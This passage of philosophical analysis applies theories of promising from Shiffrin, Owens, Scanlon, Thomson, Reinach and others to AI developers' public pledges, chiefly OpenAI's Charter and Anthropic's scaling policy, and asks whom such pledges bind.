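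The problem is smaller when a pledge can be divided. If a company promised every person a yearly payment, each could demand or refuse her share without affecting anyone else's. "Benefits all of humanity" might work like this if it meant that AGI must benefit each person separately. A halt to AGI development cannot be divided, because OpenAI cannot stop for one person while continuing for another.

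Owens adds two conditions about the parties' wills. The promisee must accept the promise, though Owens says her silence usually counts as consent because most people welcome being promised something. The promisor must also intend to bind himself, so nobody can make a promise by accident. Owens borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is an old flame standing in for his bride. Everyone watching would think he had committed himself, but Owens holds that he is still free the next day to marry the woman he loves.

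On this view, if OpenAI's leaders meant "we commit" only as a statement of resolve, they promised nothing, even if readers reasonably thought they had. Shiffrin, by contrast, suggests that acting in a way people would ordinarily take as expressing a commitment can be enough. Her test suits companies better, since several people may draft and approve a company's statement with different intentions, and outsiders have only the published words to go by.

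A speaker who wants to avoid making a promise can easily say so. In one of Owens's examples, a man tells his friend that he has decided to attend a demonstration and that the friend should plan on giving him a ride, but that he is not promising to go. This last remark removes the obligation without weakening his prediction that he will go. By contrast, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose, which weakens the prediction of success but leaves open whether Anthropic owes anyone the attempt. The Charter has no general disclaimer of either kind, which is some evidence that OpenAI was willing for people to treat its commitments as binding.

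### Promises need a point

Owens thinks that people can want authority for its own sake, so he later argued that breaking a promise can wrong someone even if keeping it would serve nobody's interests. Riedener and Schwind disagree in *The Point of Promises*. They imagine a man who promises a woman that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, when both know that there is no reason to do it. On their view, he owes her nothing. They hold that a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already has to do something for the promisee's sake, and protects that reason from some of his other reasons, but cannot create a duty where there was no such reason.

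Developers have an obvious reason to protect people from dangerous AI for those people's own sake, so their pledges are not pointless in the way the promise to count grass is. But Riedener and Schwind also exclude reasons that concern only the good of the world in general. If a woman tells a man that she will go to a bar to preserve the art of mixing drinks, and he does not care about that art, she has not bound herself to him. A pledge to secure humanity's long-term future might fail for the same reason, if the company is concerned with the survival of civilisation and not the good of the people it is addressing.

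The reason behind a promise also affects what would count as keeping it. A woman tells a friend that she will wear her red jacket so that he can spot her at a rally. Riedener and Schwind think that she may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead if she tells him in time. The duty ends if the reason for it disappears. If a pause by one company no longer made anybody safer, Anthropic could say that its pledge to pause had lost its point, which would be a better defence for dropping it than a simple change of mind.

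Anthropic was judging its own case, and someone who thinks a pause would still have reduced the danger can reject its defence. Anthropic also could not necessarily make up for the missing pause with a different kind of benefit. Riedener and Schwind describe a woman who has promised to meet a friend at the pub because he has had a bad week. She may not send him records instead, even if they would improve his week just as much, because company and music are too different for one to replace the other without his agreement. By the same reasoning, giving shares to a public fund would not discharge a promise to stop training dangerous models.

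### The friends who cannot promise

Shiffrin looks for the source of promissory obligation in close relationships. She describes two friends, A and B, who regard each other as equals and always tell the truth about their plans, but have no power to promise. Both know that a stated plan binds nobody. A very much wants to do something important with B, such as moving to a particular city, and it is worthwhile to her only if he comes too. B says that he intends to come. But he has attractive alternatives not open to A, and by the time of the move he will know more about which is best.

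A now has more to lose than B if B changes his mind. If she leaves her job to prepare for the move and he then decides to stay, she bears the loss and he has broken no duty to her. She might protect herself by abandoning the plan, although the move may be best for both of them. She might offer him favours to make the move more attractive, which would reward him merely for having more options than she does. She might make staying behind worse for him. Or she might keep arguing for the city and telling him how disappointed she would be, which could become degrading for her and tiresome for him. Shiffrin thinks any of these can damage a friendship, especially if it goes on for long.

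B cannot solve the problem by announcing his intention more firmly. Even if he says he has resolved not to reconsider, or swears it to himself on his honour, he is still free to reopen the decision and A has no say in it. A promise changes her position because B gives her his right to decide. She can then hold him to the move or release him from it, and she no longer needs to persuade him. The promise gives friends who mean to treat each other well a way to deal with the inequality between them, but it does not make A safe because, as Shiffrin acknowledges, B may still break his word.

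Shiffrin concludes that people must have the power to promise. They are capable of decent relationships, and their right to run their own lives includes a right to form such relationships, which they could not conduct properly without being able to bind themselves to one another. She admits that this argument does not show directly how the power is possible. In *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, Owens (2024) argues that her kind of explanation, the transfer theory, is mistaken. He holds that even an improved version fails because of a difficulty Hume raised, which he illustrates by distinguishing consent from choice. He bases promising on the authority interest instead.

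### The public in A's place

Parts of Shiffrin's argument apply very well if we replace the friends A and B with the public and a company building AGI, respectively. The inequality is far greater than the one between the friends. A bad decision by the company could harm people everywhere, whereas the company can usually change its plans without losing much. Like B, the company will learn more over time, and it may come to find racing a competitor more attractive than helping it. The public is also a bystander, much as A was. Whenever a developer rewrites its principles, people learn what it intends now but gain no say over what it will intend next year.

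Most people have no joint plan with OpenAI like the one A had with B. A became vulnerable to B's change of mind because she was preparing to do something with him, and she could have avoided this by staying where she was. Most people face the risks of AI whatever they do, and would face them even if no developer had ever pledged anything. The danger to them comes mainly from the company's power to build the technology, and its freedom to revise a pledge is only one part of that power.

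Shiffrin's remarks about children provide a closer comparison. Children do not choose to depend on their parents, and they persistently ask for promises even when their parents are loving and reliable. She thinks they want some acknowledged control over what happens to them. A parent who makes a promise shares power with the child in one limited matter. Shiffrin does not extend this to companies, but a defender of public pledges could say that people want promises from AI developers for the same reason. The defender would still have to explain why a developer, which unlike a parent has no personal tie to most of these people, must be able to share power with them by promising.

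The harm the friends suffer is also hard to find in the public case. A's favours and pleading spoil something that she and B both value. When citizens protest outside a company's offices or offer it tax breaks for behaving better, they may fail, but they are not ruining a friendship. The public can also pass a law to constrain the company, a power A does not have over B.

A defender of Shiffrin could reply that her real concern is equal standing, and that a society goes badly if most of its members have to plead with a few powerful companies, whether or not anyone feels affection for anyone else. That is plausible, but her argument requires the power to promise to be indispensable, and legislation looks like at least as good a remedy for that inequality. Friendships and marriages could also go on as they do now if promises to all of humanity were impossible. The vulnerability argument may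 show that people can bind themselves to their friends without showing that a company can bind itself to humanity.

### Promises to strangers

Shiffrin thinks that people can make promises to strangers as well as to those they know. She criticises theories that treat promises between strangers as abnormal, and says that such promises can help strangers to begin a relationship or to deal with each other more safely. She leaves a full account of them for another occasion. One way to complete the account would be to say that people have the power to promise because friendship requires it, but can use it with anyone. Similarly, children learn to speak by talking with the people who look after them, and can later address a crowd.

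A case from the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggests that declaring a pledge is not always enough to bind. Strangers write to someone and promise to have only two children. Shiffrin agrees that they do not seem to owe it to the recipient to keep their word. She generally holds that a promise binds unless the promisee rejects it, but when the promisee has no connection with the promisor or the thing promised, she suggests reading the promise as conditional on acceptance. She doubts that even acceptance would make the strangers' promise binding. The case might be different if the recipient belonged to a group that campaigned for population control.

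People have a much closer connection with a pledge about AGI than with the size of a stranger's family, because the technology may affect their work and safety. So Shiffrin's treatment of the letter gives no reason to dismiss such a pledge, though she does not discuss one. She does mention campaign promises, which most people regard as real promises even though voters do not seem to accept them. She asks whether being able to vote could count as an opportunity to reject these promises, but people who dislike the Charter have no vote on it.

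Most people have never received OpenAI's pledge. In *Do We Have Normative Powers*, Chang (2020) asks whether someone who uses a normative power must express her will and have another person take it up, and observes that promising and consenting seem to require communication. Shiffrin leaves open whether a promisee must receive and understand a promise.

Shiffrin believes that parents usually commit themselves to caring for a child from birth, and that their commitment has force before the child can fully understand it. Someone who thinks that OpenAI bound itself even to people who have never heard of it might find support in this example, but parents communicate their commitment to the child over and over, through actions as well as words. OpenAI has communicated nothing to a farmer who has no internet connection and has never heard the company's name.

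Shiffrin also explains promising in a way that depends less on close relationships. Someone who makes a promise invites the promisee to trust him, and it is generally wrong to invite trust and then act against the invitation. The promisee need not have believed or relied on him. A lie can be wrong even if the hearer sees through it, and she thinks a broken promise can be wrong in a similar way. Companies often invite strangers' trust, so this explanation extends to readers of the Charter more easily than the story of A and B does. It is probably the best argument any of these theories offers the public, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could have invited the trust of people it never reached.

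### What follows for the Charter's benefit pledge

OpenAI committed in its Charter to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all. On Hart's theory, people have a promissory claim only if OpenAI let them decide something, and it apparently did not. It undertook to benefit them but kept the decision about what would benefit them. OpenAI also states in the Charter that it has a fiduciary duty to humanity, but such a duty does not give people that decision. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance must act in the child's interest, even though the child cannot order him to sell the house.

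Raz's theory is more favourable to the pledge, because the pledge clearly concerns people's interests and he did not think that promisees had to want authority for its own sake. The weak point is the value of the power to make such a pledge. If a company could bind itself to everyone in words as loose as "the benefit of all", people would gain little, since they could seldom show that it had broken its promise. They would gain more if it could bind itself to exact commitments, so Raz's reasoning supports the clause on ceasing to compete with a rival and assisting it better than it supports the benefit pledge.

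On Owens's view, the pledge binds OpenAI only if OpenAI intended to bind itself and the public accepted. His reason for treating silence as consent applies most naturally to someone who knows about the promise and could object. Even if both conditions were met, each person would share authority over OpenAI with billions of others who disagree about what benefits everyone. A passenger can tell the driver that she wants to go home, but it is much less clear what any one person could require OpenAI to do under the benefit pledge.

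Shiffrin's theory gives the strongest claim to people who have read the Charter. They can say that OpenAI gave up its right to use AGI for narrower ends and invited their trust on that basis. If it later used the technology mainly to enrich its investors, they could complain that it had wronged them, even if they had always doubted its word and had lost nothing by the breach. Everyone else could make the same complaint only if a promise can be owed to someone who never received it.

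## The view that a pledge binds only towards those it assures

According to expectation theories, OpenAI's pledge creates no obligations to people who never received it, because it has not affected their expectations.

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, developed the most influential version of this view, mainly in his book *What We Owe to Each Other*. His encyclopedia entry *Promising* (Scanlon 1998) contrasts theories that derive the duty to keep a promise from the rules of a social practice with theories on which a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. He defends the second kind, and thinks such wrongs are possible even where no custom of promising exists. Liberman (2020) retells his example of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. Each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to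 promise each other an exchange.

If Scanlon is right about the strangers, the obligations a pledge creates depend on whom it has assured, so it matters less that the custom of promising things to all of humanity is so new.

### The Principle of Fidelity

Scanlon's central principle, which he calls Principle F, concerns someone (A) who gives another person (B) an expectation about what A will do. As Encarnacion (2016), in *Contract, From Promise to Commodity*, quotes it, it has six conditions, which come roughly to this:

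1. A freely and deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, unless B consents to A's not doing it.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A is trying to give B that assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A means B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.

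If all six hold, A must do the thing unless B consents otherwise or A has a special justification. The last three conditions exclude underhand ways of raising an expectation. If a man leaves his diary open so that his friend will see "help with move" on Saturday's page, he raises her expectations, but she does not know that he meant to. If he simply promises to help, the two of them meet all six conditions in a few seconds.

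Scanlon defends the principle with his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. He tests a principle by comparing the burdens of having it with the burdens of doing without it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, illustrates the comparison with a mother whose two sons are about to fly abroad. She asks the older one to promise to look after his brother. She would like to stop worrying, but mostly she wants the younger boy to be safe, and Scanlon's "value of assurance" covers both wishes. The principle puts little burden on the older son, because he can avoid being bound by saying that he means to watch his brother but may change his mind.

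OpenAI could have avoided an obligation just as easily by adding a forecast, like the one it gave about publishing, to its clause on ceasing to compete with a rival and assisting it instead.

Scanlon uses the case of a guilty secret to argue that the duty rests on assurance rather than reliance. Harold has a friend promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing episode in his past. Her promise will not change anything he does, but she plainly ought to keep it. Most people are in a similar position with AI developers, because they cannot rearrange their lives around a company's promise to stop competing. If the duty required reliance, the company would owe it to almost none of them. Under Principle F, the company owes it to them if the promise has assured them.

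### The Charter under the six conditions

The clause on stopping and assisting is the best test, because it names something OpenAI could do. OpenAI published it voluntarily, so whether the first condition is met depends on the person. The condition isn't met for anyone who has never heard of the clause, or who read it and took it for publicity.

The words about consent cause more trouble, because hardly any reader can have thought that OpenAI would stop unless she personally agreed otherwise. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn 2021) distinguishes several readings of them. On the loosest, a reader need only expect that OpenAI will either stop or have her consent not to, so anyone who expects it to stop meets the condition. On the reading Lewinsohn considers most charitable to Scanlon, a reader must expect that, unless she consents otherwise, OpenAI will stop even if its own reasons for stopping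 disappear. A reader who believed the clause only because she thought helping a rival would suit OpenAI does not expect this.

The second condition requires OpenAI to know that the reader wants assurance. A researcher worried about a reckless race probably wanted it very much, while an investor who hoped OpenAI would win the race may have wanted the opposite. OpenAI did not know most of its readers, but the condition can hardly require it to know who each of them was. An airline that promises hotel rooms to stranded passengers knows they want to be sure of a bed, even if it doesn't know who they are.

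The third condition requires that OpenAI meant to reassure people and had good reason to think it had succeeded. It presumably published its commitments partly to reassure people, though it may also have been thinking of recruits. Whether it had good reason to think it had succeeded depends on the person. It had excellent reason to think it had reassured an engineer who said at her interview that she had applied because of the clause. It could at most guess that some of the strangers who read the page and closed it believed what they read.

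Conditions four to six require knowledge on both sides. A speaker in a hall can see the audience listening, and the audience can see that he sees them. Someone reading a website may understand that the company is trying to reassure her, but the company does not know that she understands. If OpenAI only needs to know that some readers understand, then every reader who wanted the assurance and believed it may have a claim. If it must know this about each person, only those who have dealt with it directly can qualify. The LessWrong commenter whom Anthropic's employees had reassured about its scaling policy would come much closer to meeting this stricter test than an ordinary reader would, if those employees could speak for the company.

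On either interpretation, people who face the same risk can differ in whether they have a claim. Suppose two sisters live in the same town and face the same risk from AGI. One read the Charter in 2018 and believed it, and the other never read it. If OpenAI now races a safer rival, it wrongs only the first sister.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the world's 8 billion people heard OpenAI's pledge and a quarter of them believed it. OpenAI would then have assured 40 million people, or 0.5% of humanity. That is far more people than any ordinary promise reaches, but on this view the pledge would not bind OpenAI towards the other 7.96 billion.

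A useful survey of how many people a pledge assures would ask whether they knew of that particular pledge, and then ask those who did whether they expected the company to keep it. A poll on trust in AI companies would not measure this, because a person may distrust the industry and still believe one specific commitment, or trust a company's products without having heard of its pledges. Among people who know of a pledge, the share who expect the company to keep it could well be lower than general trust suggests, because those who know most about pledges have also seen companies revise them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some close observers now disregard laboratories' safety commitments, which supports this possibility but is little evidence about the wider public.

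### Donors, employees and officials

Someone may depend on a pledge without meeting the conditions of Principle F. A donor might give money because of the Charter without telling OpenAI why, so the company would not know that he wanted assurance. Scanlon has weaker principles that could help such a donor.

Principle D requires a person to take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what he will do, if he has good reason to believe that they would lose something significant by relying on those expectations. Principle L requires someone who has raised such expectations to keep others from losing by them. Principle M, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, concerns manipulation. It forbids a person to get somebody to do something by leading her to expect a return that he has no intention of making, when he can foresee that she will suffer a significant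 loss.

According to the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), Principle F requires a person to do what the other person expects, while the weaker principles often allow him to warn her instead that she is mistaken about his intentions.

If OpenAI wrote the clause only to attract donations and never meant to follow it, the donor could accuse it of manipulation. His complaint is weaker if OpenAI meant to follow the clause in 2018 and changed its mind years later. OpenAI may have taken proper care when it wrote the Charter, but it should warn him of the change before he gives again. He has no right to demand that OpenAI stop competing.

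An employee may have lost more. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job and moved her family because she believed the clause. A warning before she signed her contract would have prevented her loss, but it does her no good once she has moved. The obvious remaining way to prevent her loss is to compensate her for it, so the weaker principles could give her a claim to money or help finding another job.

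Suppose instead that an official shelved a draft rule on pausing dangerous training because Anthropic's scaling policy seemed to make it unnecessary. Early notice of a change would let her revive the draft. But most of the loss would fall on people who had never heard of the policy. Because these principles protect only those whose expectations the company raised, these members of the public could perhaps complain to the official, but not to Anthropic.

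Anthropic can also point out that its old policy warned about dropped commitments. That warning counts as some care towards an official who read the whole document, but it counts for less towards a recruit who had heard from an employee that the policy was binding.

### How a promise gets anyone to believe it

A pledge can assure people only if they have some reason to believe it. Scanlon, in a passage quoted in van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, writes that promising to come at ten and help has the same effect as saying "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." Scanlon adds that the speaker also shows that he knows it would be wrong not to turn up.

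Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) that this explanation is circular. Under Principle F, the man who promises to help his friend move owes her his help only once she expects it. But if she expects it only because he would owe it to her, she must have the expectation before she has any reason to form it.

Thomsen sets out Scanlon's answer to this kind of objection. Independently of Principle F, it is wrong even to try to give someone a false expectation about a matter that is important to her. If the friend believes that the man takes this seriously, she can infer that he intends to come. She has not yet used Principle F, so the reasoning is not circular.

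Kolodny and Wallace reply that a sincere intention may not last. The man may mean to come when he speaks and change his mind on a whim on Friday night. They think she can be confident he will come only if he has compelling reasons to, which must either predate the promise or come from the social practice of promising. They therefore combine the two theories. The man's duty not to exploit a practice that benefits everyone gives her a first reason to expect him. Once she expects him, Principle F adds a duty owed to her.

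Encarnacion thinks that they underestimate the duty of due care. In his example, Gustavo will go to the symphony only if Phil goes. Phil says that he intends to go, knowing that Gustavo will spend money because of it, but does not mention that any passing whim would change his mind. Phil then stays at home watching cartoons. Encarnacion argues that Phil was careless from the start, because he should have warned Gustavo how flimsy his intention was. A person who takes due care seriously will give a warning if one is needed, so if he gives none, his hearer can be fairly confident that he will do what he said. Encarnacion holds that this first confidence need not be strong, because Principle F then gives the promisor a further reason to perform and the promisee a further reason to expect it.

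Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, tries to derive the missing belief from the promisee's acceptance. He thinks that accepting a promise partly consists in intending that the promisor perform it, and some philosophers hold that whoever intends something believes it will happen. If both are right, the promisee's expectation comes with her acceptance. Van Roojen adds that nothing in Principle F requires one condition to hold before the others. He also thinks practice theories have a worse problem, because the first people who made promises had no practice to exploit, so it is hard to see why anyone thought they were bound.

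Encarnacion's answer works well for Phil and Gustavo, but it assumes that each of them thinks the other responds to moral reasons. Many people would not assume this about a company with billions of dollars at stake. They might still believe its pledge because the company would lose staff or customers by breaking it. Kolodny and Wallace allow that reasons a promisor already has can produce the initial confidence, so a company's self-interest could produce it too.

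### Assurance without a promise

If reasons of self-interest can assure people, it becomes less clear that the assurance creates the obligation. Lewinsohn describes Jacob, a student in his last year of school whose country is at war and whose father lies awake fearing that he will enlist. Instead of promising not to, Jacob explains that he would never want to, because he objects to the way his country is fighting, has bad shins, and has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his partner. His father is reassured. Then the relationship ends, and Jacob changes his mind about the war and prepares to enlist.

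Jacob deliberately gave his father an assurance that his father wanted, and both of them knew what he was doing. He appears to meet all the conditions of Principle F. Yet he does not seem to owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had promised.

A defender of Scanlon may say that Jacob led his father to expect only that he would not enlist while his reasons lasted. Lewinsohn answers that Jacob wanted his father to stop worrying, and a conditional belief would not have ended the worry. He then offers a case in which the assurance holds even if preferences change. Jonah tells his father that he prefers a religious college to a secular one, and adds that a respected rabbi has ruled that nobody may attend a secular college without their parents' consent. Later they both learn that the rabbi was mistaken, and by then Jonah has come to prefer a secular college. His father had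 expected him not to attend one without parental consent, even if his preferences changed, but Jonah never promised anything.

An AI executive might similarly tell an audience that his company would be mad to release a dangerous model, because a disaster would ruin it. Some listeners might come away more confident of the company's caution than anyone who has read the Charter. Under Principle F, the company could then owe them caution even after its commercial interests had changed. Most people would probably say that the executive had explained the company's incentives without promising anything. Scanlon's defenders can accept that the executive incurred a duty, but they then blur the difference between committing to do something and giving reasons for doing it. On Lewinsohn's view, the Charter's word "commit" matters beyond its effect on readers' expectations.

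### A company nobody believes

Principle F also seems to release some people who have made real promises. Shiffrin changes the story of Harold so that he is vain and anxious. He thinks his secret is too fascinating for his friend Hedda to keep, and he tells her so. Hedda sincerely promises to say nothing. If she gossips, she does what Harold expected, but she still breaks her promise to him.

Scanlon discusses the Profligate Pal, a friend who borrows money, promises to repay it and never does. When he asks for another loan, you give him the money without expecting it back. Scanlon accepts that the Pal has no promissory duty to repay you. The Pal may owe you a debt of gratitude, but what he received was "a gift, tactfully described as a loan".

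Shiffrin finds this unconvincing, because people do not usually show gratitude for a gift by handing it back. She also imagines a lender who insists he is making a deal, not giving to charity. It is hard to see why his low opinion of the Pal should cancel the debt. More generally, she worries that if gratitude or kindness can explain away the Pal's promise, they may explain away ordinary promises too, since they would often give people a reason to keep promises that the promisee does believe.

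To isolate the effect of a promise, Encarnacion compares two versions of a case about a plumber who is always late. In the first, a customer asks him to promise to come at noon, and he does. In the second, he says he will try but cannot promise. He arrives very late in both, as the customer expected, but he seems to have behaved worse when he promised. Encarnacion also imagines an incurable pessimist who cannot believe that anybody will keep their word. Under Principle F, nobody could make the pessimist a binding promise, so he would lose the right to complain when people let him down. That seems unfair to him, since a right to hold people to their word is worth having even for a pessimist.

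By the same reasoning, a developer that had broken so many pledges that nobody believed the next one would owe nobody anything under it. In the invented count, if the share of hearers who believed a new pledge fell from a quarter to a twentieth, the number of people with a claim would fall from 40 million to 8 million. The developer would still owe whatever it already owed to people who had believed its earlier pledges. But each broken pledge would mean that breaking the next one wronged fewer people, which is a strange thing for a theory of fidelity to imply.

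The same rule could prevent a trustworthy company from binding itself. Encarnacion imagines that the plumber's son, who is perfectly punctual, takes over the business and finds that false rumours have destroyed his reputation. He cannot assure anybody, so under Principle F he cannot bind himself. If people stopped believing AI companies because of what a few of them had done, a new developer might be unable to commit itself to the public even if it sincerely wanted to. Shiffrin makes the related point that people with a bad record need to be able to make binding promises to show that they have changed.

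Scanlon could say that a distrusted developer has other duties, such as a duty not to endanger people, but a rival that had never pledged anything would have that duty too, so that duty cannot explain what the pledge added. Kolodny and Wallace can say that the developer still has a duty not to exploit the practice of promising. Passi (2023) objects in *Promising by Normative Assurance* that this duty is not owed specially to the promisee. If that is right, people who doubted a pledge would have no more grounds for complaint than anyone else who benefits from the practice.

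Passi also describes a case in which the assurance comes late. An unreliable friend promises an artist that he will help her set up her work at an exhibition. She doubts him at first, but he proves dependable over the following weeks, and she decides not to pay anyone else to help. On Passi's reading of Scanlon, she still has no claim, because the expectation has to be an immediate response to the promise. Someone who doubted the Charter in 2018 and came to trust OpenAI two years later would be in much the same position.

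### Encarnacion's revision

Encarnacion replaces Principle F with Principle F*, which requires only that the promisor try to assure the promisee, as long as he means her to know that he is trying, has good reason to think that she knows it, and knows that she does. She need not believe him or even want what he promises. Under F*, the late plumber is bound to come at noon and the Pal is bound to repay his loan. A lying promisor is bound too, because he is still trying to assure somebody.

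Encarnacion's principle could make it too easy to incur obligations. Someone might bind himself to attend a party even though the host would rather he stayed away. Encarnacion answers that the host can release him, and that people who dislike obligations should be more careful about what they say. Under this principle, even the investor who wants OpenAI to win the race may have a claim that OpenAI stop, but he can waive that claim.

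The revision does avoid the awkward result that a company owes fewer people when it is distrusted. A developer that tried to reassure the public would owe something to everyone who knew it was trying, including people who didn't believe it. In the invented count, the number of possible claimants would rise from the 40 million who believed the pledge to the 160 million who heard it. The developer could not reduce that number by ruining its reputation, though fewer people might then read its next pledge.

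The other 98% would still have no claim. Encarnacion says that if he tells someone, in a language she does not understand, that he will attend her party, he does not seem to owe it to her to go, because their minds have to meet in some way. Someone who has never heard of the Charter is further from such a meeting than the host is. The revised principle also still requires the promisor to know that the promisee understands, so it remains unclear whether an anonymous reader of a website qualifies.

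Passi revises Scanlon differently. He thinks a promisor assures the promisee of something about their moral relationship, namely that he will wrong her if he fails to perform without her consent. An artist who doubts that her friend will come can still believe this, and so can a reader who has no faith in OpenAI. But OpenAI did not ask its readers whether they accepted its assurance, and Passi thinks a promisee must freely accept the assurance, since otherwise people could force unwanted promises on one another.

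## The view that a pledge nobody accepted is a vow

Passi, like many others, thinks that a promise binds only if the promisee accepts it. If this is right, OpenAI made very few promises in its Charter, because it asked nobody to accept them and hardly anyone can have written to do so. OpenAI may still have bound itself, but its commitment would be closer to a vow, and no human being would have a claim that OpenAI keep it.

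### The case for acceptance

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, treats promising as one way of giving one's word. A woman gives a man her word that something is true if she asserts it to him and invites him to rely on it, and he receives and accepts the invitation. For Thomson, giving one's word is like giving an object, in that the other person has to take it. A woman who runs around town after a man, trying to give him a photograph of her children, has not given it to him until he takes it.

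Accepting a pledge is different from caring about it or believing it. In one of Thomson's examples, she telephones a man and swears that she will eat her spinach at dinner. If he has no interest in her spinach but politely says "Okay, fine", she is bound to eat it. If he cares a great deal but tells her that he doesn't believe her, she is not bound, and he bets on her eating it at his own risk.

Thomson concludes that a promisor cannot give anyone a claim by himself. He gives the promisee a power, and she acquires the claim by using it. On this account, a developer that publishes a pledge gives its readers at most the power to acquire claims against it, and it owes nothing under the pledge to readers who don't respond.

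Roth argues that promisees should have this control because promising is supposed to benefit them, and it would be strange if people could use it to burden them. Even a promise of something the promisee wants can burden her, because she may have to decide whether to release the promisor when his circumstances change, and because he will be acting partly on her behalf. Roth imagines a promisor who gives time and money to a cause that the promisee supports. She may be glad that he is helping but dislike the idea that he is doing it for her, because she wants nothing to do with him.

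Some people probably feel this way about AI developers. A campaigner who thinks nobody should build AGI may object strongly to a company that says it is building AGI for her benefit. If OpenAI could bind itself to her without her agreement, its pledge would make her a party to a project she opposes. Being able to release the company from the pledge would not help her much, since she does not want to have to deal with it at all.

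Acceptance also removes doubt about whether a promise is welcome. In another of Roth's examples, a man promises an old friend that he will visit in May. She would rather he came later in the summer, which doesn't suit him, and she wants a May visit only because he has offered one. He may find it hard to tell whether such a half-hearted wish obliges him to go, but if she accepts, he no longer has to guess. The campaigner may have equally mixed feelings about the clause in which OpenAI says it would stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. She would like nobody to build AGI, but if companies are going to race, she would like OpenAI to drop out.

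An eavesdropper may hear a promise and confidently expect the promisor to keep it, but she cannot accept it or release him from it. Roth therefore thinks that believing the promisor will perform is not enough for acceptance, and that the promisee must communicate to him her intention that he perform. On this view, the promisee's intention settles what he will do, which is why he owes the performance to her and why she is in a special position to object if he fails.

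Sharadin (2017), in *Two Problems for Accepting as Intending*, objects to Roth's account of acceptance as intending, because people have a reason to promote whatever they intend. On that account, if Cyril promises to make Salah breakfast and Salah accepts, Salah has a reason to slice the bread. Cyril also has a reason to promise the other guests in the house that he will make Salah's breakfast, because every guest who accepted would have a reason to help. Sharadin thinks this is backwards, because people usually accept a promise so that they can stop thinking about how the thing will get done. Similarly, if members of the public accepted OpenAI's pledge, few would suppose they had agreed to help carry it out. But Roth could give up this account of acceptance and still hold that people should control which promises they receive.

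### Promising as a joint act

Margaret Gilbert gives the promisee a larger part. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin 2025) explains that, in her theory, the promisor and promisee jointly commit themselves to endorse "as a body" a plan for the promisor to do something. Each openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment and knows that the other has done so. Ordinarily, neither can cancel it alone.

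On this theory OpenAI has not yet promised humanity anything, because only OpenAI has expressed its readiness. People might also have reason to think carefully before expressing theirs, because Gilbert holds that a promisee takes on a duty not to prevent the promisor from keeping the promise. If Laura promises to telephone Sam and he accepts, he owes it to her not to take his phone off the hook. By the same reasoning, a member of parliament who had accepted a pledge to build beneficial AGI might owe it to the company not to ban the technology. If accepting a pledge creates duties like this, people should not be able to accept one merely by keeping quiet.

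Salice and Massin reject Gilbert's theory. They think Sam must leave his phone on the hook because of a general moral principle against thwarting other people's intentions, which applies to bystanders too. They also think the promisor alone makes the promise. In one of their examples, a demon announces that he will kill the next person who makes a promise, and Sam shouts to Laura that he promises never to forget her. If Sam and Laura made the promise together, the demon would have to kill them both.

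### Not rejecting, and merely hearing

Shiffrin agrees that promisees have an interest in avoiding unwanted ties to a promisor, but she thinks that being able to easily reject the promise or waive its performance protects that interest well enough. Raz similarly thought that a promisor is bound even when the person who hears the promise does not react and so has not accepted it.

Roth has several replies. If a man promises a woman something and she takes a week to decide that she wants it, Roth thinks she must check with him that the promise is still open, whereas on Shiffrin's view she has had a claim all week. Roth also argues that some promises are inappropriate overtures that do not deserve an answer, and that it would be odd if ignoring them made them binding. Finally, people might receive more promises than they can keep track of, as they do with e-mail. This last reply fits public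 pledges well, because companies publish so many mission statements and policies that nobody has time to decline them all.

Friedrich and Southwood's *Promises and Trust* (2011) leaves open whether the promisee must accept a promise for it to bind, or merely not reject it. On their view, a promisor invites the promisee to trust him to do something that matters to her. Suppose Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta, promises to be faithful in future. If she answers that she will never trust him again, she has declined his invitation. If she accepts it, or perhaps if she merely doesn't decline, another affair would betray the trust he invited. He owes his faithfulness to Berta in particular because he invited her trust.

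Friedrich and Southwood add that an invitation is genuine only if there is some chance that the other person will accept it. If someone sends a wedding invitation to a frail great-great-grandmother who everyone knows cannot leave her hospital bed, it is mainly a way of making her feel part of the occasion. A company that addresses a pledge to all of humanity on its website is in a similar position, except that the great-great-grandmother receives her invitation, while the company knows that most people will never read its pledge.

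They also think nobody can make a promise to an infant, because an infant cannot understand an invitation to trust. Humanity includes infants, so a pledge to all of humanity could not be a promise to everyone, even if the company reached every household on earth. Shiffrin would presumably disagree about infants, since she thinks parents commit themselves to their children from birth.

The German philosopher Adolf Reinach, writing in 1913, required the least of the promisee. *The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation* (2025) explains that, on his view, a promise binds as soon as the promisee knows who made it and what it commits the promisor to. If she cannot know these things, she acquires no right. OpenAI might then owe something to those who have heard its pledge, whether or not they believe it, and these are roughly the same people as under Encarnacion's revision.

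Salice and Massin defend Reinach's position with an example. Laura, who struggles to keep up her jogging, tells her flatmate Sam that she promises to go for a run at five o'clock. Sam is washing the dishes and says nothing. Salice and Massin think he now has a claim that she go, although he may never have a reason to use it. He can insist that she go if he turns out to need her room at five for an online meeting, or waive the claim if he doesn't want it.

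Reinach allowed that a promisor can make a promise conditional on acceptance. *The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation* calls this a "promissory offer" and distinguishes it from a "basic promise", which needs no acceptance. A promisor can withdraw an offer until somebody accepts it, but he cannot withdraw a basic promise once the promisee knows of it.

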